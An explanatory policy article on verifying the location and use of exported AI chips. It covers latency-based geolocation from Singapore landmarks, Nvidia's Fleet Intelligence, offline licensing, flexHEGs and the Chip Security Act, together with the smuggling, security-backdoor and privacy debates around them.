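Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the shortest possible round trip through fiber is 26 milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't respond to a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, however good its connection is. The table gives the shortest round trips from Singapore to several cities. The last column uses 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio links and some newer cables come close to it.

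| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in ordinary fiber | Shortest round trip at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

Real replies take longer than this because cables don't run straight, networks get busy and the chip needs time to sign. These delays raise the upper limit on the chip's distance, which makes the limit less precise but still correct. If a chip in Johor Bahru, 25 km from the landmark, takes 4 milliseconds to answer, the reply shows only that the chip is within 400 km. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km, which is too wide to be useful because it includes Shenzhen.

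A slow reply therefore isn't evidence of smuggling. The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, because one fast reply is enough to rule out a distant location. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal from Singapore would take about 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so a faster reply rules out Hainan and everywhere farther north in China. A chip in Malaysia would have plenty of time to sign its answer within that limit.

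Locations near a border are harder to verify. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply in less than 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and a chip that took 2 milliseconds to sign could never pass. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several landmarks can narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. But each measurement still includes the time the chip takes to sign.

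Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could slow replies by sending them on a roundabout route, or speed them up by using private, high-speed cables. Slower replies only make the test inconclusive, but faster ones can fool a verifier that estimates distance from typical internet delays. For example, if the verifier assumes that signals travel half as fast as light does in fiber, a 26-millisecond reply from Shenzhen would appear to come from 1,300 km away, closer than Bangkok. Relying only on the physical limit prevents this mistake but gives less precise results.

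The test locates the private key rather than the chip. If someone copied the key to a computer in Malaysia, that computer could respond in place of a chip in China. Anyone who controlled the landmark could also falsify the result by reporting false times.

### What Nvidia and others have built

Researchers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary. It shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work across thousands of data centers or against owners trying to defeat it.

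In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let data centers monitor all their chips. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location partly from its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The hardware news site Wccftech reported that the software would identify the country where a chip is operating.

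Fleet Intelligence became generally available in 2026 and is free. The data center installs a small program on each server to report the chips' power use, temperature and errors. The service supports Nvidia's Hopper chips (such as the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it offers attestation only on the newer chips. For an H200 in Malaysia, Nvidia would therefore rely on reports that the chip had not signed.

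Nvidia's launch post presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to keep chips running efficiently. It doesn't mention smuggling or give figures for how accurately the service locates chips. When Reuters asked whether the technology could prevent smuggling, Nvidia would not elaborate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

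Nvidia changed its position on November 30, 2026, the week Jensen Huang testified to Congress. It will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The service uses communication delays and other server data to assess whether chips are in authorized places, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) had earlier relayed a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

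This requirement could have exposed the rack in Shanghai much sooner. If the Malaysian buyer had been running the software, the rack would have stopped reporting from Malaysia when it left. But a smuggler could set up a front that claims to be a manufacturer or a university instead of a cloud company, and the requirement apparently wouldn't cover it.

Fleet Intelligence was monitoring more than 100,000 chips in November 2026. Megaspeed alone reportedly bought 136,000. The monitored chips include those at companies that joined for help managing their machines, and these companies are probably not the most likely to smuggle.

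Researchers disagree about how soon location verification could be ready. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that it could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years. Nvidia went from an announcement to monitoring more than 100,000 chips in about a year, which supports a shorter timeline for a basic version. A version that can withstand a determined smuggler may take longer.

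The cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. With three million chips to monitor abroad, even the high annual estimate is about $4 per chip.

### Proving what a chip is used for

The November 2026 export rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a cloud company may have to certify that a Chinese customer is using its chips for one. Checking that statement is much harder than finding the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) compares the problem with nuclear inspections, which can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium. Permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces for a data center inspector to find.

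In workload verification, the chip would produce evidence about the work it does. Remote attestation can already show that a server is running a particular, known program. But developers use the same general-purpose software to train recommender systems and language models, so identifying the program may not show which kind of model is being trained. The verifier would also need evidence about the model and the data, both of which customers want to keep secret.

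A simpler approach is to put a meter on each chip that counts its operations. If 1,000 chips each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second for 90 days, their meters would show a total of about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total would help check how much computing power a data center supplied. It wouldn't show whether one customer had trained a large model or 50 customers had run small jobs, unless the chips also recorded which other chips they had worked with.

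Offline licensing would limit the value of a smuggled chip. The chip would work only with a valid license, signed by a regulator or manufacturer, for a fixed amount of computing. When that amount was used up, the owner would need a new license. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, because someone could load the license by hand. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a firmware-based version that James Petrie proposed in 2024.

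Suppose a server lasts five years and each license covers three months of use. A smuggler who couldn't renew the license could sell at most three months of use, or 5% of the server's life, so the resale premium that makes smuggling profitable would mostly disappear. But licensing needs strong rollback protection, or an owner could load older firmware that doesn't check for a license. Unlike location verification, it also gives whoever issues the licenses the power to shut down a customer's data center.

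The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) credits the original idea to David Dalrymple, known as "davidad." A flexHEG would add a second processor to the AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could check claims about how the chip is used, such as the total computing power used to train a model, without revealing the model. It could also block work that broke agreed rules.

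According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adding location verification to a working flexHEG would probably take less than a year. A strong enough flexHEG could make the chip follow the rules wherever it was, so its location would not matter. That would be a large advantage over every other method of enforcing export controls, but it depends on an enclosure that nobody can open undetected.

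These designs exist mainly on paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility and finds that workload attestation, on-chip metering, hardware licensing and flexHEGs still need research and development. Commercial versions of remote attestation already exist, but the paper finds that a version secure enough for governments to rely on needs more research and development too. Governments need the extra security because a chip's owner may want to deceive a regulator, whereas a company using attestation to find faulty firmware can assume that the owner wants an honest answer.

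*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests speeding up this work by giving Nvidia a defense contract, which the government could compel the company to prioritize. For now, officials who want to know how a customer is using a chip depend on the cloud company's records.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed computer chips, proposed a law that would have regulators track chips after sale and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which he and members of both parties introduced later that month, kept the tracking but left out the requirement to block unlicensed chips.

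The original version of the Chip Security Act required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. It gave the Commerce Department a year to study further measures, such as preventing tampering and verifying workloads, and allowed the department to require them later. It also required chipmakers to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

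The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the chip security bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after the charges in the Super Micro case became public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). It gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip, but it defines the term broadly. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible mechanisms: facility inspections, company statements and location signals from chips.

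Commerce would choose among the verification methods. If it accepted companies' statements, buyers would certify where their own chips are, much as they do now. That choice should be hard to defend because the bill calls for "reliable verification," but the bill also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable," which gives an unwilling department some leeway to accept them.

Rehman (2026) also objects, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its own rules.

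Supporters are trying to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senator Banks's office republished a July 2026 news item, *Tech*, which reported that an amendment to the Senate's defense bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would put restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.
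- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment.

By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still considering the chip legislation on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Two days later, McGuire predicted that Congress would pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts. As of December 5, the Chip Security Act was not law. If it passed that month, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

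The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act rewards whistleblowers who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Tips would complement location checks, since a missing signal can show that a server is gone but not who moved it.

### Is the technology ready?

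The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, opposes the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

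The association's claim that the technology is infeasible is hard to defend, at least for newer chips, now that Nvidia has decided to make overseas neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence. The association more reasonably claims that the technology is untested. Nobody has published results from a large trial in which a skilled team tried to fool the location check, as smugglers certainly will.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that industry trade groups have created a catch-22 by saying that companies must prove the technology at global scale before Congress requires it, while opposing the requirement that would get companies to use it at that scale. Commerce could partly resolve this by starting with one country and one type of chip, and paying outside experts to attack the system before expanding it.

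### Security holes and the backdoor dispute

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that adding location verification to chips would create new vulnerabilities. Any function that responds to outside messages does give attackers something to attack. The bill's supporters reply that chips already send data on temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change.

The severity of the risk depends on what the function can do. If it can only sign a random number, an attacker who misuses it learns little beyond the chip's identity and rough location. If it can also disable the chip, an attacker who controls it might shut down thousands of servers. That makes offline licensing a much greater security risk than location verification. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act avoids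 mandating kill switches and directs Commerce to ensure that any required mechanism does not introduce exploitable weaknesses.

Foreign buyers may not trust this distinction. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors.

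Debate about the Chip Security Act seems to have fueled the Chinese concerns, according to Transformer. The regulator's claim combined location reporting with remote shutdown, but engineers can build a chip that reports its location without letting anyone turn it off. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave the regulator a reason to go beyond the evidence. Even so, a buyer in Jakarta or Riyadh can't easily inspect a chip's firmware to see whether Nvidia is telling the truth.

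Opponents fear that tracking will push these buyers toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters argue that tracking could increase American sales, because BIS could approve more exports if it had a better way to detect diversion. The supporters' argument seems stronger while Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at a reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approved.

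### Privacy

A location check needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply. It doesn't read the customer's data, and a result such as "within 400 km of Singapore" adds little to what the seller already knows from the shipping address.

Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia much more. It reports how heavily the owner is using each chip, how much power the chip draws and which faults occur. A cloud company might reasonably worry that this information could reveal details of its business to Nvidia. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and says that the program can't change a server's settings. A government could address the remaining concern by requiring only the location check and leaving the monitoring optional.

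### Chips that don't answer

Timing works only when a chip is switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that it can't detect diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The servers in the Super Micro case would not have responded while a logistics firm repacked them for China, and neither would the hardware in Megaspeed's unopened boxes.

A chip's failure to respond can still be useful evidence if someone knows which chips should be responding. BIS or Nvidia could give a buyer 60 days after delivery to connect its chips, and send an inspector if any weren't connected by then. Some chips will fail to respond for legitimate reasons. In a data center with 16,000 chips, if 1% were off for repairs at any time, 160 wouldn't respond on a given day. But if repairs were random, the chance that a given working chip would be off at three checks a month apart would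 be about one in a million. A smuggler could claim that missing chips had broken, so owners would also need to return broken chips or prove that they had destroyed them.

Some legitimate owners, such as banks and government agencies, keep their servers off the internet for security. BIS or an auditor could inspect their chips in person instead. But that exception would give smugglers a reason to claim they also need to stay offline, so BIS should expect more evidence from a new trading company that asks for it than from a central bank.

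Chips that companies have already sold are a larger problem. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of them to China, and a new law won't make those chips report their location. A firmware update could add location verification to some older chips elsewhere, but the owner has to install it, and a smuggler won't. The committee's version of the bill also covers later transfers of chips within or between foreign countries. That could reach honest owners who sell used servers, but it would miss secret sales.

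An owner might also tamper with a chip to obtain its key or make it run altered firmware. No chip is completely secure against someone who can work on it in a laboratory. How much an attack matters in practice depends on its cost and how many chips it works on. If a smuggler had to spend $50,000 of expert time on every chip, tampering would usually cost more than the chip was worth. But if every chip of the same model had the same software flaw, smugglers could use it to defeat the system at almost no cost per chip until the manufacturer found and fixed it.

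### Who has to cooperate

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip or renting it over the internet, and neither can an inspector's visit. The check could replace the part of an end-use statement that covers where the chips are, but the seller would still need other evidence of who will use them and why.

On-chip verification also still requires trusting companies. The owner has to install the software and keep the chips connected. The manufacturer has to protect the keys, keep the firmware secure, run the attestation service and report bad results. In Nvidia's system, Nvidia both profits from selling the chips and decides whether they pass, so it may hesitate to report a large customer. Its incomplete count of Megaspeed's chips shows that its records can be badly wrong even when the company is looking for a problem.

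BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by having someone other than Nvidia run the landmarks and send every result directly to the government. Nvidia would still have to supply the public keys and a list of the chips it had made, but it couldn't quietly ignore a failed check. Owners would have a reason to cooperate if BIS refused new licenses to companies whose chips stopped responding. As with inspections, though, this threat would do little to deter a shell company.
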